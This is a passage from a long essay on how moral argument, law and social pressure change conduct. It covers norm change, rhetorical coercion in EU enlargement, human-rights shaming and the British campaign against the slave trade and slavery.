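A campaigner with limited time has some reason to skip moral argument and work on legislation. A tax authority that warns people about fines gets more of them to pay than one that appeals to their conscience, and a law reaches people who would never listen to a moral argument.

But laws that contradict social norms often fail. China's Manchu rulers banned footbinding in the seventeenth century with little effect. Bicchieri and Mercier say that government bans on genital cutting rarely work, because a family that obeys still risks its daughter's marriage prospects and its own standing. They cite the legal scholar Dan Kahan's argument that harsh penalties for widely accepted conduct can backfire, because police become less willing to arrest, prosecutors to charge and juries to convict, which strengthens the norm. Milder laws often do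 better. Gabon and Senegal, for example, let couples choose between monogamy and polygamy in the marriage contract instead of banning polygamy, and Bogotá banned guns only at weekends.

Social norms can persist after the law changes. Women in Saudi Arabia gained the right to drive in 2018, but the American Economic Association's *Gender roles and misperceptions* (2020) notes that they still faced a lot of social pressure to conform to traditional norms.

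A law can change what people think others believe without changing their own views. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people thought public support for it was higher and rising, but their personal attitudes hadn't changed. McAdams's theory would predict this pattern.

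Comparing policy with moral argument is also slightly unfair to moral argument, because arguments help decide which laws exist. Helms voted for debt relief after Bono's appeal, but anyone who measures only what happened after the vote will credit the policy with all of any gains to governments. Policy probably changes conduct more when officials can enforce it and people mostly accept it already. When neither is true, someone has to persuade people first.

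### Choosing an equilibrium or changing preferences

A campaign chooses among existing equilibria when people would already behave differently if they expected others to. In the formula p ≥ 1/g, these people have a g above 1 and lack only confidence that others will change too. Most of the Saudi husbands who responded to the figure seem to be in this position. If g is below 1, more confidence won't help, and a campaign has to change what people want or the penalty for refusing.

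Tostan tries to change first what families want and then what they expect others to do. According to Bicchieri and Mercier, its classes begin with values that the villagers already hold, such as respect for human life, rather than with an attack on genital cutting, which is tied to many other beliefs about religion, marriage and virtue. Participants discuss what follows from those values, and once they also learn about the health risks, they can see for themselves that the practice conflicts with them. This may change what a family wants for its daughter, and a public declaration then assures the family that others will act with it. Discussing the practice too early could do harm, because if people don't dare to criticise it, everyone leaves the meeting more convinced that the others support it.

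*Silence Begets Violence* (Green and colleagues, 2018) describes a campaign in Uganda that showed villagers short films encouraging them to speak out about violence against women. Villagers became less inclined to punish those who reported it, and violence fell substantially. The expectation that someone would speak out could be enough to deter violent men, even if they had not become kinder.

Bicchieri suggests finding out which kind of change has occurred by asking people what they would do if most others behaved differently. A mother who has come to think female genital cutting is wrong will say she wouldn't cut her daughter even if her neighbours started again, while one who stopped because her neighbours stopped will be less sure. People may not know what they would do, or may give the answer that sounds respectable. Their answers can also change, since a rule they first followed because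 others did can become part of their conscience, especially if they grew up with it.

Revealing what people privately think helps a reformer only if most of them already agree with her. If most Saudi men had opposed women's work, the same experiment could have made the few who supported it more cautious. The private approval that most of them did hold may have come from economic change, schooling, foreign television or arguments they had heard years earlier. A researcher who looked for the effects of those arguments when the men first heard them might have found that husbands agreed but their wives still didn't work outside the home.

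## Pressure without persuasion: hypocrisy and public shaming

The Saudi husbands mostly acted on a view they already held, but a moral argument can also change the conduct of someone who never accepts it. The French president François Mitterrand was reluctant to let the former communist countries join the European Community, which became the European Union (EU) in 1993. According to the memoirs of his adviser Hubert Védrine, he found it morally awkward to resist them. In 1991 France signed treaties with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia that officially supported their hopes of joining, but France kept obstructing any commitment by the Community as a whole.

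### How to corner an opponent

The political scientists Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson call this kind of pressure rhetorical coercion. In *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007), they argue that persuasion is a poor explanation of why rhetoric matters. Researchers can't easily tell whether a politician has changed her mind, but they can see which replies she can make in public.

Their model has a claimant, an opponent and a public whose support both want. The claimant frames the issue and draws a conclusion about what should be done. The opponent can dispute the framing, the conclusion or both. If she has no reply that the public would accept, she has to give way, whatever she privately thinks.

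Krebs and Jackson apply the model to the Druze, an Arab minority in Israel who campaigned for equal treatment as citizens:

1. **The opponent has publicly endorsed a principle.** Israeli leaders had long treated military service as the mark of a good citizen.
2. **The claimant shows that it covers the case.** The army conscripted Druze men, so they could say that they had earned the same rights as Jewish soldiers.
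3. **An audience is watching.** Israeli leaders needed the support of Jewish voters, who took military service seriously.
4. **Every available reply costs more than giving way.** The leaders could hardly belittle military service or deny that the Druze had served.

Most Muslim citizens of Israel did not serve, so they couldn't make the same argument.

"Compel" is a slight exaggeration, because the opponent can always refuse and accept the consequences. The argument works as an incentive by making those consequences worse. People in Michigan whose neighbours could see whether they had voted faced the same kind of pressure.

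### What hypocrites can't say

In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), a translation of a chapter first published in English in 1995, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster assumes that everyone in a debate is rational and self-interested. He admits that this view of people is too bleak, but he uses it to ask why selfish people would argue from principle when they could trade threats and promises instead. He reasons that if they do, it must be because they gain by presenting their interests as principles.

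Disguising self-interest as principle limits what speakers can ask for. Elster's *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997) describes two constraints. The consistency constraint discourages speakers from dropping a principle as soon as it becomes inconvenient. The imperfection constraint discourages them from choosing a principle that fits their own interests too neatly, because listeners will see through it. A minister who owns an orchard and wants a tax cut for orchards might therefore propose one for all small farms, which would also benefit dairy farmers she cares nothing about.

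Publicity strengthens the consistency constraint, but it can also stop people from changing their minds. The convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787 met in secret. James Madison later explained that this left members free to revise their opinions, whereas they would have felt obliged to stick to positions they had taken publicly at the start.

Neither constraint limits speakers much when they have many principles to choose from. Elster thinks there are hundreds of plausible-sounding norms of fair pay, so any competent union or employer can find one that suits it.

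### Shaming the European Community

In 1990 the former communist countries had little to bargain with. In *The Community Trap* (2001), the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig notes that the European Community accounted for roughly 40 to 65 per cent of most of these countries' trade, while they accounted for no more than about 5 per cent of its members' trade. Of the Community's twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early commitment to admit them. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland feared losing subsidies, and France feared that Germany would gain influence. Forecasts suggested that admitting them without changing its policies would require the Community to increase its budget by between a fifth and two thirds.

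The first result was what one would expect from the balance of power. The applicants got association agreements, which opened trade but gave them no vote and no farm subsidies. The Community also kept protection for agriculture, textiles and steel, where the applicants were most competitive. Yet in June 1993 its leaders agreed that the associated countries would become members. Negotiations with five of them began in March 1998, and eight former communist countries joined in 2004.

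Schimmelfennig argues that supporters of enlargement shamed opponents into accepting it. The Community's founding treaty allowed any European state to apply, and its leaders had spent the Cold War lamenting the continent's division, which required nothing of them while the Iron Curtain stood. After it fell, Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, complained about leaders who made fine speeches "with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

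The reluctant governments had three possible replies. They could reject the principle of a united, democratic Europe, but their own membership was based on it. They could question their critics' motives, which might work against Margaret Thatcher, whom many suspected of wanting a weaker Community, but not against Václav Havel or Lech Wałęsa. Or they could say, truthfully, that the applicants weren't ready, but supporters were asking only for a promise of eventual membership.

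It is hard to refuse to promise something that is years away. Suppose admitting new members in ten years' time will mean a loss of 5 for a government whose discount factor is 0.8 a year. Today that loss is worth only 5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.5, so the government will sign a declaration promising membership if the embarrassment of refusing would be a loss of 1. Ten years later it faces the full loss of 5, but breaking a promise it has repeated at every summit might mean a loss of 6, so it admits the new members. If the applicants had asked for immediate membership at the start, it would have refused.

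Schimmelfennig's main evidence is that the reluctant governments barely discussed the goal of membership at summits, though they fought hard over minor trade concessions. When Belgium, France and Italy insisted in 1997 that the EU reform its institutions first, they took care not to look as if they were blocking enlargement. He admits that he has no direct evidence of how the arguments affected anyone's thinking. Governments might also have kept quiet because enlargement didn't worry them very much.

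### Was enlargement in their interests anyway?

Moravcsik and Vachudova (2003), in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement*, think that enlargement needn't have worried the existing members. The ten countries then due to join had a combined output of less than 5 per cent of the EU's, and would add 100 million consumers to its market. One study they cite put the existing members' long-term gain at about €10 billion, well over the cost to the EU budget. A stable neighbourhood would also mean less nationalist conflict and more manageable migration. The newcomers stood to gain more, an estimated €23 billion to €50 billion, so they wanted the deal more and accepted worse terms. The EU capped its payments to them at 4 per cent of their GDP and made them wait for full farm subsidies and for the right to work in other member states.

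This explains the terms very well, but it doesn't fully explain why the EU offered membership instead of sticking with association. Moravcsik and Vachudova point out that industrial trade was almost free before the newcomers joined, which kept the cost of admitting them low but also meant that existing members already had many of the benefits. A gain for the EU as a whole also doesn't explain why Spain or Portugal agreed, since they expected to lose.

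Schimmelfennig wrote before the members settled the final terms, which shifted much of the cost to the newcomers. Reluctant governments may have foreseen that they could shift it. The moral argument probably secured a promise that most members would not otherwise have made in 1993, and hard bargaining then limited what it cost them. Moravcsik and Vachudova themselves give idealism a "supporting role", and say that governments profess it most strongly when it coincides with their interests.

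Later cases suggest that shame is a fairly weak constraint when a government has a strong reason to resist it. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024) includes a test by Ulrich Sedelmeier of eleven formal vetoes against countries trying to join the EU or NATO. If Schimmelfennig is right, only governments that have drifted away from liberal democracy should veto a candidate without a reason based on shared principles. Three vetoes fit this prediction, four contradicted it and four were unclear. Greece and Slovenia, for example, were democracies in good standing, but Greece blocked its northern neighbour for years because it objected to the name Macedonia, and Slovenia held up Croatia over a maritime border.

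Schimmelfennig replied that formal vetoes are rare because members usually raise their objections informally. He added that many of the awkward cases came before the liberal norms were established or after the consensus on them had broken down. His reply is reasonable, but the theory then needs a way to tell in advance whether a consensus is strong enough.

Sandra Lavenex, another contributor, points out that EU members have also endorsed refugees' right to protection in treaties and in their own laws. They have still invested heavily in stopping refugees from reaching places where they could claim it. Their hypocrisy is at least as easy to expose as Mitterrand's was, but many of their voters want them to keep refugees out.

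### Who escapes the trap?

Ukraine applied to join the EU five days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and became an official candidate that June. President Volodymyr Zelensky argued that Ukrainians were fighting for the values on which the EU was founded, and EU leaders soon repeated the argument. The invasion also gave them new security reasons to help. Antoaneta Dimitrova argues that these security reasons can't be the whole explanation, since the United States, Britain and Canada supported Ukraine without offering it anything like EU membership. But those countries had nothing like it to offer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the moral argument from that of the EU's own interests.

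Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, was much harder to shame. He had promoted "illiberal democracy" for years, so reminding him of liberal principles did little. In December 2023 he left the room while the other leaders agreed to open negotiations with Ukraine. According to Dimitrova, he did this as part of a deal in which the Commission released €10.2 billion for Hungary that it had frozen over violations of the rule of law.

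Other politicians avoid the pressure by keeping quiet. In *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse*, Hunter, Wunsch and Bélanger analysed more than 1,700 statements about enlargement in the European Parliament between 2019 and 2024. After Russia invaded Ukraine, members who already favoured enlargement became more committed and extended their arguments to Moldova and Georgia, but sceptics did not change their minds. The radical-right Identity and Democracy group urged caution at first, but after June 2022 its members mentioned Ukraine only eight times in the statements studied. Public opinion may have made opposition too risky to voice, but keeping quiet did not commit them to voting in favour.

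### Naming and shaming over human rights

Human rights organisations try to shame governments that have no wish to join any international organisation. The effect is hard to measure because they tend to criticise the worst offenders, who would probably have kept abusing rights anyway. Simply comparing governments that were criticised with those that were not can therefore make criticism look useless or even harmful.

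Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Governments that were publicly criticised often improved political rights afterwards, but killings and torture continued and sometimes got worse. She suggests that some governments can change a law more easily than they can control their police. Others may hold an election to satisfy critics abroad and then use violence to win it. Matthew Krain (2012), however, studied mass killings between 1976 and 2008 and found that criticism tended to make them less severe.

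Criticism seems to work better when it has other support. Amanda Murdie and David Davis (2012) studied the activities of more than 400 human rights organisations and found that criticism did little by itself. Governments tended to improve when the organisations were also active inside the country, or when other governments and international bodies joined in.

In a 2015 campaign, the US government publicised the cases of twenty women whom other governments had imprisoned for political reasons. Rachel Myrick and Jeremy Weinstein (2022) compared them with women whom the State Department had considered for the campaign but left out, and with other women imprisoned in the same countries. The featured women were much more likely to be released. The publicity had broken a deadlock among American officials, who then used private diplomacy and specific inducements to get the women out. Interviews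 with officials and an analysis of news coverage gave little sign that the campaign had embarrassed the foreign governments.

The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten (2018) studied the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states assess each other's human rights records. Governments criticised their strategic partners more gently, but they were more likely to accept criticism from a partner, whom they had more to lose by offending, than the same criticism from another state.

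Criticism from a rival can backfire. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones found that China's state media sometimes publicise foreign criticism of the country's human rights record instead of hiding it, particularly when it comes from the United States. His survey evidence suggests that people who see such criticism as an attack on China can become less critical of conditions at home. The government can then gain support by defying critics who had hoped the public would side with them.

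### Why does the audience care?

Binmore could accept nearly all of this. The governments responded to incentives without having to become more moral. But the incentives exist only if some audience is willing to punish hypocrisy, and that willingness also needs explaining. If Denmark would think less of France only because Germany would otherwise think less of Denmark, we still have to explain why Germany cares.

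On Binmore's view, the chain of punishers can form a circle, in which each person punishes offenders because others are watching, and those others watch because someone is watching them. By the folk theorem, this can work even if nobody cares about the principle for its own sake. Elster similarly argues in a footnote to *Alchemies of the Mind* that when everything happens in full view, anyone who fails to punish an offender can expect punishment himself, so there is no need to trace the chain further.

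But punishment can sustain almost any rule, so the circle doesn't explain why people enforce this principle rather than another. Binmore could say that history made the principle a focal point, and that a good argument makes violations of it easy to notice, much as a written constitution does.

The audience may also have a selfish reason to dislike hypocrites. *The function of hypocrisy norms* explains the rule against hypocrisy as a way to penalize people for exaggerating their commitment to a social norm. Spain might not care about Poland, but if France breaks its word to Poland, Spain has some reason to doubt what France has promised Spain. This explains why people mind inconsistency, but a government can become consistent by giving up the principle, as Orbán largely did. Giving it up will hurt the government only if somebody values the principle itself.

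Seabright's genuine reciprocators would value it, and a few of them may be enough. Elster compares his argument to a model by David Kreps and colleagues (1982), which relies on the kind of doubt about other players that Skyrms describes. A politician who can't tell sincere voters from cynical ones has to be careful with all of them. Some people punish wrongdoing even when it leaves them worse off, as the Düsseldorf students did, and as British families did when they gave up slave-grown sugar.

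A politician facing a hostile crowd would behave the same way whether its members were sincere or only afraid of each other. The two kinds of crowd should differ once people begin to suspect that nobody else cares any more. Purely selfish members would then stop punishing, while sincere ones would keep objecting and might bring others back.

Even a sincere audience may have no way to make a government listen. Stewart Sweeney, in Pearls and Irritations' *The moral animal in a world of power*, writes that "You can win the argument and still lose the decision". He thinks moral language brings change only when organised power backs it, for example when courts and watchdogs can enforce a right. The human rights evidence mostly supports him. But he also says that power needs legitimacy to be usable, and the Commission's part in enlargement illustrates this. The Commission went beyond its instructions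 when drafting the association agreements and added a line saying that the agreements would help the applicants towards membership. Its drafting role let it add the line, but no member formally objected, though any could have.

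## The slave trade and long-run moral change

Enslaved Africans in Britain's colonies had less bargaining power than Poland and Hungary, which could sign treaties and embarrass ministers at summits. The enslaved had no vote and no government to speak for them, and their owners already had their labour without having to bargain for it. If moral argument helped to free them, it did so when the balance of power was about as unfavourable to them as it could be.

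In May 1787 twelve men met in a London print shop and formed a committee to campaign against the slave trade. The historian Adam Hochschild, whose book on the campaign was reviewed in Revolutionary History, estimates that well over three quarters of the people alive at the time lived in slavery, serfdom or some other kind of bondage. Parliament banned the shipping of slaves in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. The slaves of the West Indies gained full freedom in 1838, 51 years after the meeting.

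### People who cannot bargain

Equilibrium theories explain morality by people's ability to help or harm each other. In these theories, Adam treats Eve well because she would otherwise retaliate. A pig can't retaliate against a farmer, and someone born in 2200 can't punish us for the climate they inherit. Slaves could work slowly, run away or revolt, but they usually suffered far more for it than their owners did.

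Hume saw the difficulty in 1751. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to ever make us feel the effects of their resentment. We would be "bound by the laws of humanity to give gentle usage" to them, he wrote, but we would owe them no justice. He added that Europeans, because of their greater power, had been tempted to think of American Indians in this way.

The folk theorem doesn't rule out protecting such people, because the powerful can police each other. Suppose a citizen who goes on exploiting slaves gains 1 in every round but loses 1.5 in every later round because his neighbours shun him. He does at least as well by stopping if 1.5δ is at least 1, which means δ is at least 2/3. Selfish citizens who are patient enough could therefore sustain abolition. But they would all be richer at an equilibrium where nobody gave up anything, and Binmore expects competition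 between groups to favour efficient arrangements. His theory therefore explains how the protective rule could last much better than it explains why selfish people would choose it.

One reply is that people sympathise with the weak, so the weak count in other people's payoffs even though they have no moves of their own. Binmore holds a version of this view and thinks people first treated strangers as honorary relatives by mistake. He borrows Peter Singer's image of an expanding circle and notes that Jesus deliberately tried to widen it by making everyone a neighbour. The abolitionists' emblem, which showed a kneeling African asking "Am I not a man and a brother?", invited people to widen the circle in the same way.

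The weak may also find allies who gain something by taking up their cause, or they may resist until exploiting them is no longer worthwhile. Of the two, only alliances could help pigs and future people. Gauthier accepted the limit in *Morals by Agreement*, where he put animals and the unborn "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

### What Binmore has to explain

Binmore thinks it can be pointless, or even harmful, to urge reforms a society isn't ready for. He asks what anyone would "have gained by urging the abolition of slavery in classical times", since even Aristotle believed that barbarians were slaves by nature.

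Binmore may well be right about Athens. But a sensible observer could have said the same about Britain in 1780, when its merchants dominated the slave trade and the Church of England owned plantations in Barbados. If "ready" means only that the reform later succeeded, his advice can't help anyone decide whether to campaign.

People were already arguing against slavery before 1787. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), say that most Britons had long thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but that there was no significant support for acting against it before the early 1780s. Binmore therefore has to explain why the campaign succeeded when it did, and why so many people with nothing to gain from the slaves supported it. He also has to explain why Britain didn't gradually return to the trade, since he expects a change in social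 indices to wear off when it goes against the balance of power.

### Was the trade already dying?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued that the West Indian plantations had been in decline since American independence and that British industry no longer needed them. He thought the campaigners were sincere but succeeded because the economy had turned against the planters. This explanation would suit Binmore and is close to the maintenance reading, since it implies that moral argument made respectable what Britain had material reasons to do anyway.

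In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher attacked the economics, arguing that Britain destroyed a trade that was still profitable. The figures in Kaufmann and Pape largely support him. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

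Williams's case still has some support. David Beck Ryden argued in 2009 that a sugar glut in the years before 1807 left planters short of money and political allies. The glut may help explain why they lost the vote that year, but it is a poor explanation of why Britain spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades.

The industrialists' interest in free trade also counts against Williams's argument. Free traders wanted cheap sugar, and the cheapest sugar came from slave plantations in Cuba and Brazil. When Parliament ended the extra duties on foreign sugar in 1846, demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil rose sharply.

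### Petitions and sugar

The London committee asked people all over the country to petition Parliament. Parliament received 102 petitions against the trade in 1788, with probably more than 60,000 signatures, and 519 in 1791–92, with about 390,000. Kaufmann and Pape put the second total at slightly less than a fifth of the number of adult men.

In 1789, a group of 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned Parliament to end the slave trade because it was inhuman, even though they expected to sell fewer goods to Africa as a result. Signing took little effort, and no single signature would decide whether the cutlers lost their customers. But they could have stayed silent, and they had no reason to expect anything from the slaves in return.

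Giving up sugar was a sacrifice each family made for itself. In a 1791 pamphlet, William Fox calculated that a family that normally used five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one African by abstaining for 21 months. Thomas Clarkson, who travelled the country for the committee, guessed that 300,000 people had stopped using West Indian sugar. He was a campaigner and had no way of counting them, so the true number may have been much lower. According to the Earthbound Report (2018), the movement pioneered boycotts, campaign newsletters and book tours.

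Fox's argument worked like the meat class at Riverside. He told people how buying sugar harmed others, and a reader who accepted this had a reason to stop whether or not the neighbours did. Some families must have been following fashion, but those who gave up sugar in private are good evidence of a preference effect. The boycott didn't end the trade, which required votes in Parliament. The Commons supported gradual abolition in 1792, but the Lords stalled it. In 1796 a bill failed by 74 votes to 70, and its sponsor, William Wilberforce, complained that enough of his supporters to pass the bill had been at the opera.

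### Why 1787?

In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the American war turned common antislavery opinion into a movement. During the war, each side accused the other of hypocrisy over slavery. In his account, losing the colonies in 1783 then made Britons anxious about the character of their empire, and opposing the slave trade became a way to show that Britain still deserved its power. The campaigners also had their own aims, such as making religion respectable in public life.

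Blackburn's *Gunboat Abolitionism* gives a similar account of the final stage. By 1807 Parliament expected Congress to ban slave imports into the United States within a year, and didn't want to leave the "moral capital" to the Americans. Britain and the United States passed their laws against the trade within a few weeks of each other.

National prestige can explain later decisions too. *Do ourselves credit and render a lasting service to mankind* argues that Britain acted against the Barbary pirates, who enslaved Christian Europeans, to make its conduct look consistent with its professed principles. Britain had lectured other governments about African slaves, so it could be accused of ignoring European ones. It used warships in response to the same pressure that Schimmelfennig describes in the European Community.

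Brown's explanation fits the selection reading fairly well. Many Britons already disliked slavery, but before the war they had no reason to think that a campaign would achieve anything or that anyone would admire them for joining it. Once they had reason to think so, they acted on the opinions they already held. The explanation leaves open why opposing slavery in particular was admirable, since a country looking for prestige could have sought it in other ways, such as building a larger navy.

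In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that the moral cases against slavery, duelling and footbinding were familiar long before the practices ended. He attributes the end of these practices to people coming to see them as a stain on their own honour. He thinks British workers had a special reason to oppose slavery because it treated manual labour as degrading. This also fits the selection reading, since a sense of honour depends on whose respect a person wants and what they expect those people to respect. But the evidence on workers is mixed. According to Kaufmann and Pape, working-class radicals were the weakest part of the coalition, and their leaders complained that middle-class abolitionists cared more about black slaves abroad than about exploited workers at home.

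### A principle presented as a war measure

In 1806 British abolitionists presented their principles as matters of national interest, whereas Elster's politicians present their interests as principles. Britain had captured several French colonies in the West Indies and expected to return them when the war ended, so supporters of a new bill argued that it was foolish to supply those colonies with slaves. Parliament banned the trade to them in May. Both sides had been appealing to the national interest for years. Petley (2015) describes how defenders of the slave trade appealed to the navy and national security, and how abolitionists adapted those arguments as the war changed the situation in the colonies.

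Kaufmann and Pape call the war argument a thin pretence that fooled no one. When an opponent accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of using it to disguise abolition, he replied that if so he would be "glad indeed, not of the disguise, but of the abolition". An excuse that everyone sees through can still be useful, because a member who disliked appearing sentimental could vote for the bill and give the war with France as his reason.

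The following February the Commons voted to abolish the whole trade by 283 to 16. Few of the 283 can have been devoted to the cause, since Wilberforce could usually count on only about thirty committed members. The West India interest had about as many. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the rest of Parliament, which very few people had elected, needed to show that it listened to the public. Abolition was an easier way to do this than letting more people vote, since most of the losses would fall overseas. For these members, the petitions worked by giving them a political incentive to support abolition.

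### A minority with pivotal votes

Abolitionists found after 1807 that planters treated their slaves no better, and in 1823 began a campaign to free them. Its core was the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Baptists, Quakers and Methodists. They made up only about 6 per cent of the adult population in the mid-1830s. But many were shopkeepers, artisans and small farmers who gained the vote under the Reform Act of 1832, so Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate.

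Suppose that four fifths of the Dissenters vote for the Whigs, the more reform-minded of the two main parties, and that the Whigs win by 8 points overall. The Dissenters account for 12.6 points of that lead (16.8 minus 4.2), so if they all stayed at home, the Whigs would lose by 4.6. Even a Whig leader who cared nothing about slavery would have a strong reason to keep their support. Real elections were often this close, with gaps between the main parties of 4 to 16 points from 1835 to 1857.

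In the 1832 election, abolitionists published lists of candidates who had pledged to vote for emancipation, and voters elected between 140 and 200 of them. The new government was slow to act, so in May 1833 campaigners sent Parliament more than 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. More than 300 delegates marched to Downing Street, and Parliament passed the emancipation act that summer.

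Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, each side votes for the other's favourite policy, but the abolitionists agreed on nothing except slavery and had no votes to trade on other issues. A party that allied with them could gain only their support at elections and credit for its association with a popular cause.

This explains how a minority got its way, and it fits the incentive effect for nearly everyone in government. It doesn't explain the Dissenters' own motives. Kaufmann and Pape don't think most of them acted from equal concern for all human beings. The Dissenters saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the established church and the aristocracy, which kept them out of universities and public office. The missionaries whom planters had harassed were often the Dissenters' friends. Many Dissenters also believed that God punished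 whole nations, and that Britain's loss of America was a warning.

A man who votes against slavery because he fears God's punishment is in a sense acting out of self-interest. If a sermon persuaded him that the punishment was coming, it changed his beliefs about the consequences, not what he ultimately cared about. It is still a preference effect in the terms used here, because neither his earthly rewards nor his view of what other people would do had changed. Binmore can say that the Dissenters pursued their goals consistently, but not that material self-interest explains their behaviour. Kaufmann and Pape's account therefore supports the transformation reading for the committed minority, whose convictions then changed the incentives of everyone who needed their votes.

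Dissenters' pivotal votes can't explain the abolition of the slave trade in 1807, when few Dissenters could vote, and Kaufmann and Pape admit that they can't test their theory on the case they built it from. Voting also lets people act on their morals with little personal sacrifice, as it did for the Swiss who voted about cows. A modest conviction shared by many voters could therefore produce a policy far more expensive than any of them would have paid for alone.

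### Revolts, compensation and practical trial

In 1791 enslaved people rose against their owners in Saint-Domingue, the richest French colony, and in 1804, after defeating Napoleon's attempt to restore slavery, they founded Haiti. Blackburn says that the revolt, together with the panic over the French Revolution, doomed reform in Britain for a time and persuaded Wilberforce to stop pressing it. After 1804 Britain and Haiti were in effect allies against France, and abolition no longer looked like a French idea.

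The British public reacted differently to a large revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831. Planters' militias killed hundreds of black people, burned Baptist and Methodist chapels and tried to court-martial two missionaries. The public was much more disgusted with the planters than with the rebels. Forty years of campaigning had probably changed how people interpreted the news, though the attacks on chapels also gave Dissenters a grievance. In 1832 the abolitionist leader Thomas Buxton warned the Commons that keeping slavery would lead to civil war in the colonies.

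Hirsch, in *The myth of Britain's 'clean break' with slavery*, calls the 1833 act a hard-won victory led by black campaigners. Resistance certainly made slavery more dangerous and expensive to keep, which petitions couldn't do. Like Eve's garden, it changed what the weaker side could secure without anyone's goodwill. But Britain had put down slave revolts before without freeing anyone, so revolt alone doesn't explain the 1833 act.

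In a 2014 lecture on moral progress and the abolition of slavery, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people with power over others are bad judges of their own conduct, because their position biases their reasoning and they can ignore anyone who disagrees. In her view, argument alone seldom corrects them. They also need contention, such as petitions, boycotts and revolts, which forces them to answer, and then a practical trial, in which a society lives by the new rule and sees the results.

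Parliament unintentionally set up a test of immediate emancipation. Its 1833 act required most slaves to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for several more years, because members feared that slaves weren't ready for freedom. Antigua's legislature skipped this stage and freed everyone in 1834, and the disorder that planters had predicted did not follow. Elsewhere, apprentices resented the forced labour and owners treated them no better than before. After another round of petitions, the government ended apprenticeship in August 1838.

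The trial also disappointed abolitionists, who had hoped that free workers would grow sugar as cheaply as slaves. By the 1840s it was clear that they didn't, but Britain kept emancipation anyway. Seeing emancipation tried can explain how people stopped fearing it, but they must also have valued freedom for its own sake. Anderson's account fits the transformation reading, provided that we credit resistance and experience as much as argument.

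The government paid £20 million to the owners, about £25 for each of the 800,000 people it freed, and nothing to the slaves. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the payment at about 5 per cent of GDP and defends it as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. Most abolitionists opposed it because they believed nobody could own a person. Kaufmann and Pape think it passed mainly because the upper classes, who still dominated Parliament, didn't want to set a precedent for taking property. Although the moral argument had settled that slavery would end, the people with power still decided who would be paid, as they usually do.

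### What it cost and why it went on

Britain then spent decades bribing and coercing other countries into giving up the trade. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that suppressing it killed about 5,000 Britons, mostly through disease, and cost 1.8 per cent of national income a year between 1808 and 1867.

| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies for traders | 0.55% |
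| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Sugar shipping | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |

The items add up to 1.95 per cent, although the published total is 1.78. Most of the estimate is business that Britain might have done, which is hard to know because merchants who lost one trade could put their money into another. The three items paid from public funds add up to 0.22 per cent, almost the same as the 0.23 per cent that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. Britain did make a sacrifice, but the headline figure probably overstates how large it felt.

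When the Royal Navy's campaign against the slave trade peaked around 1850, more than 14 per cent of its fleet was hunting slave ships. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but they did little to reduce the trade as a whole. These figures come from a study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, which Marginal Revolution describes. Gwee and Tan find that ideology was the main factor in how members of Parliament voted when critics tried to end the patrols. This is evidence against a purely material explanation of the votes, but it doesn't show whether members were following their own consciences or their voters'.

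Conscience probably influenced at least one important politician more than voters did. McGregor finds that public opinion had a limited effect on Lord Palmerston, who ran British foreign policy for much of the period. Palmerston acted from a sense of moral duty, humanitarian feeling and a wish to advance Britain's economic and imperial interests. Kaufmann and Pape's explanation relies more on the Dissenters' votes.

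Britain did little to persuade the countries that held out longest. In 1850 its warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil passed an effective ban on the slave trade. Brazil was responding to force, whatever Britain's own motives were. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against treating the campaign as a model and argues that it shows why liberals need to use force sparingly.

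Britain's moral commitment was strong enough to keep the navy patrolling against the slave trade, but consumers were not willing to pay more for sugar indefinitely. Keeping out slave-grown sugar raised their bills by at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. In 1841 the abolitionists helped to bring down a government that wanted to admit it, but Britain removed the duties five years later. By the late 1840s ships were taking more than 78,000 slaves a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the peak in the 1780s.

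### Do better arguments win in the long run?

The abolition of slavery is a single case, and historians can always disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Opinion polls cover many issues over several decades, so they allow a more systematic test. The Swedish researchers Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and their colleagues have a theory about which moral positions gain support over time.

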